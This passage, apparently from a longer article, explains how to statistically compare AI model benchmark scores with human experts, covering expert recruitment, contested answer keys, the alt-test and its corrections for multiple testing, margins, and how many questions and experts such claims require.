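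*ABC-Bench* decided in advance that its experts needed a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of practical molecular biology or cloning, and two years of programming in Python. The researchers checked CVs, allowed up to five hours per task, and used screenshots and comparisons with AI answers to look for cheating. They paid $200 for each finished task, whether or not the answer was right. Kelly and colleagues excluded anyone who had written or reviewed the question, since they might already know the answer.

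Even a well-qualified person is an expert only on some questions. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%, but one scored 94.1% on questions in his own field. Giving everyone every question ensures that their scores cover the same questions, but it also tests people outside their specialities.

Researchers can instead give each expert questions from that expert's own area. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this for its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, SecureBio found that a score of 31% exceeds the median score of experts who answered subsets chosen to match their expertise. This design shows specialists at their best, but it recreates the mismatch between generalist and specialist unless researchers also score the model on each expert's subset.

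Small subsets are also a problem because a head-to-head comparison needs enough answers from each expert. Calderon and colleagues recommend switching to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume that averages follow a bell curve, for any expert with fewer than 30 answers. They would much rather researchers collected more answers.

Calderon and colleagues also describe a workaround. If three people answered one set of 20 questions and three others answered a different 20, an analyst can pair one person from each set and treat the pair as a single person with 40 answers. The analyst then repeats this with other pairings and averages the winning rates. Calderon and colleagues call the method "not ideal" because combining people with different habits can add noise and make it harder for the model to win.

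Merging people's results can also hide that the model did worse than one of them. If one person gets 18 of 20 right and another gets 8 of 20, the merged "expert" scores 65%. A model that gets 14 right on each set scores 70%, which beats the merged score but is 20 points below the stronger person's.

### When the answer key is uncertain

An answer key made from experts' opinions can hide real differences in skill. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simple model. Suppose five doctors vote on whether an x-ray shows a disease, and the majority answer becomes the key. If the vote is three to two, another doctor with the same training has about a 60% chance of matching the key, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin.

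On 100 such x-rays, the doctor has about a one in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more, regardless of skill. If nine in ten doctors agree on each x-ray, that chance rises to 99%, while the coin-tosser still averages 50. Contested questions therefore narrow the gap between experts' and non-experts' scores.

Elangovan and colleagues tested this on a collection of chest x-rays. Five radiologists had set the answer key, and three others had provided the human comparison. Those three matched the key about 95% of the time when the five had all agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two.

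The radiologists' lead over the AI models also depended on how much agreement there was on the x-rays. The study measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real cases without raising false alarms. For spotting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous x-rays, more than 0.22 ahead of both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On the most contested x-rays, they scored 0.72 and the models scored about 0.76. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists led Gemini 3 by only 0.02 overall but by 0.35 where the key was unanimous.

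Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when overall scores are below 80%. To do this, researchers need to record the votes behind each answer in the key as well as the winning answer. Unanimous x-rays are probably the easiest to read, so the results on them don't show who is better at the difficult ones. A key based on opinion can't show that either, and it would hide the advantage of a model that was better than the doctors. Only an independent standard, such as a later biopsy, could reveal that advantage.

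Reviewing the humans' wrong answers is an easier way to check the answer key. Kelly and colleagues had a reviewer examine all 248 wrong human answers to their candidate questions, and the reviewer attributed 244 of them to the person rather than to the question or the key.

### What published studies report

Few published baselines come with this much information. *HumanVQA* found a human baseline in 49 benchmark reports, 47 of which stated the human accuracy. In 28 reports, the human score appeared without the number of participants. One report gave a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. *HumanVQA* stresses that missing details don't prove a study was careless. But without those details, a reader can't tell whether a model that beat the human score was given the same test.

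*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for much of the missing information. Developers should justify any unusual summary of the human scores and report the number of experts, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. The report should also cover how much time the experts had, which resources they could use and what motivated them. Developers must disclose important differences between the human and AI tests, such as marking people only on questions within their expertise. They must include all this in their own report even if another organisation ran the human test.

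Several of these requirements draw on a 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues about human baselines. *STREAM* cites their complaint that reports describe models as "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were, and their evidence that many baselines rest on very small samples. It also cites their warning that researchers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the scores less comparable.

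Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. The reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 gave human scores for it, but Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

*STREAM* does not require question-by-question results, so a developer could meet all of its criteria for human baselines without giving readers enough data to compare the model with even one expert. Some benchmarks go further. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about industrial machines, compared a human expert with its models on the same 60 items, using the same rules for partial credit. It also describes a larger baseline of 102 items, with results for each item. *HumanVQA* promises to release more than 35,000 individual human responses along with the models' answers to the same questions.

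## Testing the model against each expert, step by step

An analyst with one row of data for each answer an expert gave can run the version of the alt-test that Calderon and colleagues adapted to answer keys.

### The six steps

The first four steps apply to one expert at a time and use only the questions that this expert answered.

1. Score the model's answer and the expert's answer to each question against the key. If answers are simply right or wrong, the possible scores are 1 and 0.
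2. Give each side a win indicator for each question. The model's indicator is 1 if the model scored at least as high as the expert, and 0 if it scored lower. The expert's indicator works the same way, so a tie gives both sides a 1.
3. Subtract the model's indicator from the expert's. The difference, d, is −1 when the model did better, +1 when the expert did better, and 0 when they tied.
4. Run a one-sided paired t-test on these differences. The test statistic is t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n), where d̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of questions and ε is the margin. For a claim that the model outperforms humans, ε is zero. A strongly negative t favours the model.
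5. Apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction to the p-values from all the experts.
6. Divide the number of experts whom the model still beats by the total number of experts. The result is the winning rate, ω.

The model's advantage probability against that expert, ρ, is the mean of the model's indicators. The difference d̄ is the expert's advantage probability minus the model's. The null hypothesis in step 4 is that the model's advantage probability is no higher than the expert's minus the margin. The standard error, s / √n, estimates how much d̄ would vary from one set of similar questions to another.

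### Three experts and 100 questions

In the invented exam, a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. We have only these totals, so a paired test needs an assumption about who got which questions right. Suppose there are 100 questions, and the model and the experts make their mistakes independently. An expert who scores 80 would then correctly answer 56 of the 70 questions that the model got right and 24 of the 30 that it got wrong.

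| | Against each 80-scorer | Against the 20-scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 14 |
| Only the model right | 14 | 56 |
| Only the expert right | 24 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 24 |
| Mean difference, d̄ | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| t | +1.64 | −8.18 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.95 | below 0.000001 |

Against each 80-scorer, d is +1 on 24 questions, −1 on 14 and 0 on the other 62, so its mean is +0.10. The standard deviation is 0.61 and the standard error is 0.061, which gives a t of 0.10/0.061 = 1.64. A positive t can't be a win for the model. Against the 20-scorer, the standard error is also 0.061, but the mean difference is −0.50, more than eight standard errors below zero.

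For the correction, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With m experts, the threshold for the i-th smallest p-value is (i/m) × q / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), where q is the target false discovery rate, usually 0.05. For three experts, the sum is 1.83 and the thresholds are 0.0091, 0.0182 and 0.0273. The p-value for the expert who scored 20 is far below the first threshold, and the other two are far above theirs. The model beats one of the three experts, so ω is 0.33.

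The analyst has to start from the largest p-value and work down. Once a p-value is at or below its threshold, that expert counts as beaten, and so does every expert with a smaller p-value. If the three p-values were 0.010, 0.012 and 0.025, the smallest would be above its threshold of 0.0091, but the largest would be below its threshold of 0.0273, so all three experts would count as beaten. Whether an expert counts as beaten can therefore depend on how the model did against the others.

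### What counts as doing better

With right-or-wrong scoring, d̄ is the expert's accuracy minus the model's, because questions on which they tie add nothing. For each expert who scored 80%, d̄ is 80% minus 70%, or +0.10. The overlap between the expert's answers and the model's affects only the standard error.

This makes the t-test close to McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. McNemar's test counts the two kinds of disagreement and divides the difference between the counts by the square root of their sum. For the experts who scored 80, this is (24 − 14) / √38, or 1.62, nearly the same as the t of 1.64. The exact version of McNemar's test is the coin-toss calculation used earlier for the model that led an expert by 70 to 60.

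Calderon and colleagues advise using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for an expert with fewer than 30 answers. This test drops the ties and ranks the remaining differences by size. With right-or-wrong scores and a margin of zero, the remaining differences are all the same size, so the exact Wilcoxon test is equivalent to the coin-toss test. An analyst could therefore use the coin-toss test for every expert, however many questions each answered.

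When answers are graded, the indicators record who did better on each question but not by how much. Suppose the model scores one mark more than the expert on 70 questions and five marks less on the other 30. The alt-test gives a t of −4.3, which clearly favours the model. Yet the model's average is 0.8 marks lower, and a paired t-test on the marks finds the expert significantly ahead. Similarly, a model that forecasts a 71% chance of an event that happens wins the question against an expert who gave it 70%. The alt-test therefore supports the claim that the model more often gives the better answer. If big mistakes matter more than small ones, the analyst should test the difference in marks instead.

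A lopsided answer key can distort the comparison even when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "no disease" for 90 scans and "disease" for 10. A model that always answers "no disease" gets 90 right. An expert who correctly identifies 77 of the healthy scans and 8 of the diseased ones gets 85, so the model wins on the raw count. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item in such cases by the inverse of how common its correct label is. The two groups of scans then count equally, and the model scores 50% to the expert's 83%.

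### Wins, losses and undecided comparisons

A winning rate of 0.33 doesn't show whether the other two experts are better than the model or the test couldn't detect a difference. To find out, the analyst can run the same test in reverse, with the null hypothesis that the expert has no real advantage over the model.

For each 80-scorer, the reverse test gives a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05 even before any correction. The coin-toss calculation gives 0.072. The full result is one win, no losses and two undecided comparisons, although the best estimate is still that each 80-scorer is ten points better than the model.

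That verdict depends on the assumption of independent mistakes. The same scores of 70 and 80 are compatible with very different overlaps.

| Overlap between the model and each 80-scorer | Only the model right | Only the expert right | p-value for the expert's lead | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 20 | 30 | 0.079 | undecided |
| Independent mistakes | 14 | 24 | 0.053 | undecided |
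| Slightly greater | 13 | 23 | 0.048 | undecided |
| As large as possible | 0 | 10 | 0.0006 | loss |

The model would lose both comparisons if each 80-scorer missed no more than six of the questions that the model got right. This could easily happen on a real exam, since questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. The model beats the 20-scorer however their correct answers overlap, so the three totals are enough to establish that win. Only the question-by-question results can show whether it loses the other two comparisons.

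The corrected results in the table treat the three reverse tests as a separate set. Correcting all six tests together would be stricter, lowering the smallest threshold from 0.0091 to 0.0034, but it would not change any of these conclusions.

Researchers should publish the numbers of wins, losses and undecided comparisons, because the same ω can result from very different sets of results. Suppose a model beats four experts out of ten. If the other six comparisons are undecided, the model may well be better than most of the group, but if they are losses, it is probably worse than most of it.

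### How the original test differs

The original alt-test has no answer key, so it leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator agree with the remaining annotators. If the model and two annotators call a review positive and a third annotator calls it negative, the model wins against the third annotator, because it agrees with both of the others and the third agrees with neither. The model ties with each of the first two because it gave the same label as they did. Numerical ratings are scored by their distance from the remaining annotators' ratings.

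The other difference is the margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), whose team includes all three inventors of the alt-test, classify it as a non-inferiority test in their paper on a successor, *AltRA-Test*. A non-inferiority test shows that a substitute is not worse than what it replaces by more than an agreed amount. With a margin of zero, it becomes a test of superiority.

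The margin can decide whether the model wins a comparison. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rate how well chatbots handle ordinary questions and questions that contain false assumptions. To justify this, they ran the alt-test against three graduate students with a margin of 0.15. The model won all six comparisons, including one in which it and the student had identical advantage probabilities of 0.892.

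The published rates and numbers of questions are enough to repeat the test with a margin of zero.

| Questions | Annotator | Model closer to the other two | Annotator closer | Published p-value, margin 0.15, corrected | p-value with margin zero, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (74) | 1 | 11 | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary (74) | 2 | 12 | 8 | 0.0016 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary (74) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0.0068 | 0.50 |
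| False assumption (72) | 1 | 12 | 10 | 0.0077 | 0.34 |
| False assumption (72) | 2 | 43 | 6 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| False assumption (72) | 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |

Without the margin, only one of the six wins remains. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model could stand in for a student, and a margin is reasonable for that purpose. But the six wins don't show that the model rates answers better than the students do. Anyone who cites a winning rate as evidence that a model is better than people should check the margin first.

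Calderon and colleagues have since added simulations that support the same conclusion. They generated labels with known true values and controlled how often the model and the annotators replaced the true label with a random one. When these rates were equal, the model passed at a margin of 0.2 with fewer than 50 items, but not at margins below 0.1. To pass at a margin of zero, the model needed a replacement rate more than 30 percentage points lower than the annotators'.

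The latest version of their paper also advises a smaller margin when annotators agree poorly with one another. The instructions for testing whether a model outperforms humans have not changed, but they moved from appendix C.5 to D.5 because new simulations were added.

### Why a high advantage probability can mislead

In the 100-question example, the model does at least as well as each 80-scorer on 76 questions: the 14 that only it got right, the 56 that both got right and the 6 that both got wrong. Its advantage probability is therefore 0.76 against each of them. It is 0.94 against the 20-scorer, and the average over the three experts is 0.82. Calderon and colleagues describe this average as the probability that the model does as well as or better than a randomly chosen annotator. The description is accurate, but readers could take 0.82 to mean that the model outscored most of the experts,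 when it scored lower than two of the three.

Ties explain most of the gap between the impression and the result. With right-or-wrong scoring, the model can't lose on a question it answers correctly, so ρ is always at least as high as the model's accuracy. Questions that both the model and the expert get wrong raise ρ further. A model that got every question wrong would have a ρ of 0.80 against the expert who scored 20, because the two would tie on the 80 questions that the expert also got wrong.

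The advantage probability is also higher when the model is right on the same questions as the expert. Depending on the overlap, a model that scores 70 can have a ρ anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90 against an expert who scores 80. A model that scores 80 can have a ρ as low as 0.80 against the same expert, so the weaker model can have the higher ρ. Resembling the annotators is useful in a model that has to replace them, but it doesn't help us decide whether the model knows more than they do.

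Ties also distorted one of Calderon and colleagues' results. On a data set of ratings of machine-written summaries, the small open model Mistral had the highest average ρ, 0.62, although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the humans'. Most of its advantage came from ratings of consistency, where annotators gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral gave the top mark about as often, and its ρ for consistency was 0.87. The other models, which gave the top mark only about 30% of the time, had a ρ of about 0.45.

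Subtracting the experts' advantage probabilities from the model's removes the effect of ties. The three experts' probabilities are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.44, which average 0.72. Subtracting this from the model's 0.82 gives 0.10, the same as the model's ten-point lead over the experts' average score of 60. The subtraction is therefore equivalent to comparing average scores, and it is just as sensitive to one weak expert. Listing both probabilities for each expert, as Wang and colleagues do, is more informative.

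Some researchers rely on the advantage probability, ρ, because they have too few answers per person to calculate a useful winning rate, ω. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used ρ for this reason, since its 288 annotators rated only ten pairs each. ρ is a sensible way to describe agreement, but a high value can't replace the missing significance tests. In Calderon and colleagues' main results, GPT-4o had an average ρ of 0.77 both when judging emotional support for queer teenagers and when comparing chatbot conversations. With a margin of 0.2 on both tasks, its ω was 0.75 on the first and zero on the second.

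### Is half of the experts enough?

Calderon and colleagues set the original test's pass mark at ω = 0.5, which they take to mean that the model is more likely than not to have an advantage over a human annotator. They suggest a stricter pass mark for high-stakes work.

They also describe a model that reaches an ω of 0.5 as beating the majority of annotators, but when the number of annotators is even, it may have beaten only half. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed their test on word associations with an ω of exactly 0.5, having beaten four of eight crowdworkers. A model could also pass by beating two of four experts while losing significantly to the other two, even though it wouldn't have outperformed most of them.

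In other cases the threshold is too demanding, because an undecided comparison counts against the model just as a loss does. A model that is slightly better than every expert may have an ω of zero if the test is short. An ω below 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the model is worse than most of the experts.

A yes-or-no rule makes sense for someone deciding whether to hire annotators or use a model, but a claim about human and machine ability doesn't need one. A paper can report in its abstract that the model was significantly better than four of the eight experts and significantly worse than one, and that the comparison was inconclusive for the other three. Readers can then judge whether those results support the headline claim.

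Calderon and colleagues also allow researchers to give better-qualified people more weight in ω. If the three people in the exam example had weights of 80, 80 and 20 from an earlier qualification test, a model that beat only the last would have an ω of 0.11 instead of 0.33. This limits the credit a model can get for beating a weak expert, but researchers should fix the weights before they see the results.

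### What the false discovery rate guarantees

Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% means that, over many studies, the share of declared wins that are false averages at most 5%, counting a study with no declared wins as zero. If the model has no real advantage over any expert, every declared win is false, so the chance of declaring any win is at most 5%. Without a correction, that chance was 64% in the earlier example of 20 equally good experts and independent tests.

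The guarantee doesn't cover each individual study. When a model beats one expert, as in the exam example, the share of false wins is either zero or 100%. False wins also tend to occur together, because every test uses the same model's answers. Most studies of a model that shouldn't win might then contain no false wins, while an occasional one contains ten. Calderon and colleagues write that the correction ensures that ω doesn't overestimate the true percentage of wins, but it only makes a serious overestimate unlikely and can't prevent one in a particular study.

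Controlling the false discovery rate also doesn't limit how many real advantages the test misses, and it covers only the comparisons that the analyst includes. If a study covers five subjects with three experts in each, Calderon and colleagues recommend correcting all 15 p-values together and then calculating ω for each subject. Researchers who test a dozen models against the same experts and report only the most successful one should likewise include all of those tests in the correction.

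### Whether the stricter correction is still necessary

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is a stricter version of the older Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which doesn't divide by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For three experts, the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds are 0.0167, 0.0333 and 0.05. In the original tests, each annotator's score measures agreement with the other annotators. The tests therefore depend on one another, which is why Calderon and colleagues chose the stricter version.

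An answer key removes that connection, since each expert's score depends only on the expert's own answers and the key. But every test still uses the same answers from the model. In the 100-question example, the differences for any two experts have a correlation of 0.57, even though everyone makes mistakes independently.

Comparing several experts with the same model makes the p-values rise and fall together, which is a less troublesome kind of dependence. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli, who introduced the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli correction in 2001, also proved that the older Benjamini-Hochberg correction still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. These comparisons will often come close to meeting that condition.

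The results of tests against different experts can be negatively correlated. Suppose one expert knows only chemistry, another knows only biology, and the model gets nearly everything right in both. The model gains ground against the chemist on the biology questions, where it ties with the biologist. A larger share of biology questions would therefore widen its lead over the chemist and narrow its lead over the biologist. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction remains valid under any pattern of dependence.

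The choice of correction can decide the outcome. Suppose a study has ten experts, and six of the p-values are 0.02 while the other four are 0.5. The older correction sets a threshold of 0.03 for the sixth-smallest p-value, so the model beats six experts and ω is 0.6. The stricter correction sets that threshold at 0.010, so the model beats none of them. If the study has an answer key and the experts have similar backgrounds, the older correction is defensible as long as the researchers commit to it before seeing the results. The stricter one is safer when the experts have complementary specialities.

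## How many questions and experts the count needs

A model gets 7 questions right on a ten-question test, and an expert gets 2. Six questions are answered correctly only by the model and one only by the expert. If the two were equally good, the model would have an 8 in 128 chance of winning at least six of those seven questions, so the exact one-sided p-value is 0.0625. Although the model got more than three times as many questions right, this p-value is too high to count the expert as beaten, even before any correction for multiple tests.

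A model's winning rate, ω, depends on the length of the test as well as on the model's ability. To beat a single expert at the 5% threshold, the model needs at least five questions that only it gets right and none that only the expert gets right. If there is one question that only the expert gets right, the model needs at least seven that only it gets right.

### How many questions a lead requires

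Suppose a model would get 70% right on an endless supply of similar questions, each of ten experts would get 65%, and everyone makes mistakes independently. The number of questions needed to show that the model is better than one of these experts is approximately

n = (a + b)² × v / L²

where L is the model's true lead and v is the variance of the question-by-question differences. The number a is how many standard errors the lead must reach to be significant, and b is 0 for an even chance of a win or 0.84 for an 80% chance (statisticians call this chance the test's power).

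Here L is 0.05 and v is 0.4375. With ten experts, the corrected threshold is about 0.017 if the model beats them all, so a = 2.12. The model then needs about 790 questions for an even chance of beating any particular expert and about 1,530 for an 80% chance, though it needs far fewer if its lead is larger.

| True scores, model and expert | Questions for an even chance | Questions for an 80% chance |
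|---|---|---|
| 70% and 65% | 790 | 1,530 |
| 70% and 60% | 200 | 390 |
| 70% and 50% | 50 | 100 |

Halving the model's lead roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. A 100-question exam can therefore show that a model is better than experts who trail it by 20 points, but it usually won't detect a lead of five or ten points.

Fewer questions are enough if the model and the expert tend to get the same ones wrong. If the model alone is right on 10% of questions and the expert alone on 5%, the lead is still five points, but v drops to about 0.15. The model then needs about 260 questions for an even chance and 520 for an 80% chance. Researchers can estimate the overlap beforehand with a small pilot study.

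In the example with ten experts, the model is better than every one of them, so the true share is 100%. But the expected ω is below 0.1 on a 100-question test and above 0.85 on a 3,000-question test. On an extremely long test, however, trivial leads become wins. With about 75,000 questions, the model would have an even chance of beating an expert who trailed it by half a point. A later model could therefore have a higher ω than an earlier one just because researchers gave it a longer test.

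### How the threshold tightens as experts are added

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction makes each win harder to establish as the number of experts grows, especially if the model beats few of them. The table gives the number of questions needed for a 50% chance of a win when the model's true score is 70%, the expert's is 65%, and their mistakes are independent.

| Experts | Threshold if the model beats only one | Questions | Threshold if it beats all of them | Questions |
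|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 470 | 0.05 | 470 |
| 3 | 0.0091 | 980 | 0.0273 | 650 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 1,500 | 0.0171 | 790 |
| 20 | 0.0007 | 1,790 | 0.0139 | 850 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 2,160 | 0.0111 | 910 |

With 50 experts instead of three, the count needs about 40% more questions if the model beats every expert, and more than twice as many if it beats only one. The older Benjamini-Hochberg correction would keep the most lenient threshold at 0.05 for any number of experts.

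These increases are modest compared with the effect of a smaller lead, so recruiting more experts does little harm to a study of a clearly superior model. It does more harm when the model is better than only a few of the experts, because its real wins must then meet the strictest thresholds, and a short test will probably miss them.

### Why "outperforms" needs more data than "can replace"

Calderon and colleagues measured the effect of test length by repeatedly drawing three annotators and a fixed number of items from each of their ten data sets. For each data set, they used the model with the highest average advantage probability, ρ. As the number of items grew, ω rose steeply, while the average ρ stayed about the same and varied less from draw to draw.

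Their results for GPT-4o-mini, which judged the emotional support that chatbots offered to queer teenagers, show that ω can fall sharply in smaller samples while ρ barely changes. On the full data, with four experts who judged about 640 items each on average, ω was 0.75 and ρ was 0.76. In random draws of three experts and 100 items, ω averaged 0.10 and ρ averaged 0.78. The model agreed with the experts about as well as before, but the smaller samples rarely contained enough evidence for a win.

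With a margin, ε, of 0.2, the best model usually needed fewer than 100 items to pass the alt-test, and fewer than 50 on half of the data sets. With a margin of 0.1, it typically needed between 100 and 150. It never passed on three of the ten data sets, regardless of the number of items. Calderon and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 items are enough in most cases.

That advice applies to replacing annotators, not to claims that a model outperforms people. The margin ε adds to the model's lead, so L in the formula becomes the lead plus ε. With ten experts and a true lead of five points, the model needs about 30 questions for an even chance of a win at a margin of 0.2, about 90 at a margin of 0.1, and 790 at a margin of zero.

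With 200 questions and a margin of 0.2, a model can have a 50% chance of "beating" an expert who is ten points better. If the margin is zero, even a model as good as the expert can't win reliably, no matter how many questions there are.

Calderon and colleagues also varied the margin for four language models. With a margin above 0.3, the models passed on almost every data set. With a margin below 0.05, all four had an ω under 0.5 on every data set except one, in which crowdworkers worked out the star ratings of restaurant reviews. All four models dated from 2024, and current ones would probably win more often. In the newer replacement test by Omar and colleagues, which also allows a margin, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 data sets with at least one prompting method.

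The data sets in the margin experiment had no answer key, so it couldn't measure how often the same models would have beaten experts on questions with known answers. But the results show how many successful replacements depend on the margin. Researchers usually need much more data or a much better model to show that a model is superior to experts than to show that it is an acceptable substitute.

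### A study with ten answers per person

*STATe-of-Thoughts*, which presents a method for getting more varied writing from language models, used GPT-5-mini to judge which of two arguments was more persuasive. To check those judgments, the researchers paid members of the public to compare arguments for banning single-use plastics. In the final sample, 288 people each judged ten pairs from a pool of 50. The paper calls the winning rate "uninformative" for this design and relies on the average advantage probability of 0.841.

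The researchers were right to drop ω, because it was almost certain to be zero however good the model's judgments were. With ten answers per person, the smallest p-value the exact Wilcoxon test can give is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.001. With 288 people, the strictest corrected threshold is about 0.00003. For the model to beat anyone, it would have to beat at least 36 people at once. At a margin of zero, 36 would be enough only if each of them had disagreed with the model on all ten pairs and taken the less popular side every time.

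Using ρ instead was reasonable, but 0.841 is less impressive than it looks. Participants had to choose one argument from each pair, so the model and a person tied whenever they made the same choice, and ρ counts ties in the model's favour. Any two people agreed on 56% of pairs. If a randomly chosen person replaced the model, that person would tie with another on 56% of pairs and take the more popular side in about half of the other 44%. This would give the replacement a ρ of about 0.78, only about 0.06 below the model's.

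If the model agreed with individuals about as often as they agreed with one another, its 0.841 would mean that it took the more popular side in about 64% of its disagreements with them. That is respectable for a task on which people agree so little. But the paper gives no margin of error for it, and the model made only 50 judgments, compared with 2,880 by humans. It matched the majority on 36 of the 50 pairs, or 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 83%. On average, 65% of people took the majority side, which is well inside that range.

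Recruiting another 288 people to judge the same pairs would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of pairs. The study therefore supports using GPT-5-mini as a stand-in for a member of the public on this topic, but it doesn't establish that the model is a better judge than the people.

The researchers could have collected nearly the same number of judgments by having 57 people each rate all 50 pairs. At the pace of the actual survey, this would have taken each person nearly an hour. If the 64% estimate is right, the model would have had roughly an even chance of beating each person at a margin of 0.1, but at most about a one-in-six chance at a margin of zero. This design would have made ω useful for deciding whether the model could replace people, but claiming that the model is better than them would still have required more pairs.

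Many data sets are unsuitable for a person-by-person count. Crowdworkers often stop after a few items, and some tasks are so demanding that nobody completes many. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 data sets did not meet the requirements of existing replacement tests, which need a record of who gave each answer and need the same people to have labelled all the items. Tests that pool everyone's answers need fewer answers from each person.

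### From the experts tested to the profession

A headline such as "AI outperforms radiologists" is about the whole profession, but ω describes only the radiologists who took the test. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* similarly points out that in psychology experiments, the proportion of participants who show an effect does not by itself formally generalise to the population.

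If the tested experts are a random sample of their profession, an analyst can calculate the smallest share of the profession that the model would plausibly beat. Suppose the model beats all three experts in a study. If it would beat only 37% of the profession, its chance of beating three randomly chosen members would be 0.37³, or about 5%. So 37% is the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which means that a perfect score against three experts is compatible with failing to beat most of the profession.

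The bound rises quickly with more experts. The last column of the table gives the number of wins that would raise the bound above half of the profession.

| Experts tested | Lower bound if the model beats all of them | Wins needed to show it would beat most of the profession |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | impossible |
| 5 | 55% | 5 |
| 10 | 74% | 9 |
| 20 | 86% | 15 |
| 50 | 94% | 32 |

With 14 wins out of 20 (an ω of 0.7), the lower bound is still just under 50%, so a study that only just reaches the alt-test's pass mark of 0.5 provides little evidence about most of the profession.

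Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) develop this kind of inference for psychology and brain imaging in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*. They test for an effect in each participant separately and use the number of significant results to estimate how common such results would be in the population. Their calculation allows for false positives. If every test uses an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, this reduces the lower bound from 37% to about 34% when the model beats all three experts, and from 86% to about 85% when it beats all 20.

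This method requires every individual test to have the same false positive rate. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction doesn't meet this condition, because it makes each expert's threshold depend on the results for the others. An analyst who wants to generalise to the profession should therefore count wins at a fixed threshold, and report the corrected ω separately as a description of the experts tested.

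The bound also depends on how researchers found their experts. Three radiologists from one hospital may have had the same training, and volunteers may be unusually keen or have more free time than most experts. The bound applies only to the questions on the test. Researchers compare every expert with the same set of model answers, so if those questions suit the model, adding experts will only confirm that the model does well on that test.

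### Why the count is usually too low

Since ω counts undecided comparisons as losses, it is usually lower than the share of experts the model is truly better than. Suppose a model is better than 80% of a profession, but the test is so short that it detects each advantage only half the time. Apart from a few false wins, the model will beat about 40% of the experts on average. If it beats four out of ten experts, the lower bound is 15%, far below the true 80%.

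Testing more experts doesn't remove this bias. With 1,000 experts, the estimate would be very precise but still wrong, at about 40%. In simulations by Ince and colleagues, the average estimate likewise depended mostly on the number of trials per participant. Adding participants made the estimate less variable, but this benefit shrank above about 50 people.

In one of their simulated experiments, 11 of 50 participants showed a significant effect after 20 trials each. But the simulation drew each participant's true effect from a bell curve, so practically nobody had an effect of exactly zero. With 500 trials each, about 35 of 50 people from the same population would be expected to show a significant effect.

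Ince and colleagues address this by estimating the share of people who would give a true positive result in that particular experiment. They note that this is only a lower bound on the share who have the effect. For a model and a profession, the equivalent is the share of experts whom the model would significantly beat on a test of that length. The 37% and 86% bounds are therefore still valid minimums for the share of experts the model is truly better than, but the true share may be much higher.

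To correct the count, an analyst would have to assume how large the model's leads are, since this isn't known in advance. The assumed size gives the chance of detecting a real advantage, and if the assumption is right, dividing the count by that chance turns the 40% back into 80%. The corrected figure will still be too low if most of the true leads are smaller than assumed, and too high if most are larger.

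Ince and colleagues also estimate how many people have an effect above any chosen size, which loses less information than a single yes-or-no threshold. For experts, this would give the share the model beats by at least five points, ten points and so on. The method requires each person's result to vary randomly by the same amount when there is no effect, so it works best when the experts answer similar numbers of questions.

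To show that a model is better than most of a profession, a study needs enough experts and enough questions. With 20 experts, the model has to beat 15. If its true lead over each expert is five points, as in the earlier example, each expert has to answer about 1,700 questions for the model to have an 80% chance of beating that expert. That is nearly 35,000 expert answers in total. With a lead of 20 points, about 115 questions per expert are enough, or 2,300 answers in total. The person-by-person count is therefore practical when the model is far ahead, but for small leads it needs more answers than most groups of experts would agree to give.

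## Comparing with the whole group while keeping track of individuals

A person-by-person count needs many answers from each expert, especially when the model's lead is small. An analyst with less data can compare the model with the experts as a group and still account for differences between individual experts, which a simple average ignores.

### How far to trust a human average

The three people who scored 80, 80 and 20 average 60, but another three people from the same profession would probably have a different average. The standard error estimates how much the average typically varies between such groups. It is the standard deviation of the experts' scores divided by the square root of the number of experts, here 34.6/√3, or 20 points. The model's 70 is half a standard error above the human average, which gives a t of 0.5 and a one-sided p-value of 33%. The 95% confidence interval for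 the profession's average runs from below 0 to above 100, so these three scores don't support any general claim about the profession.

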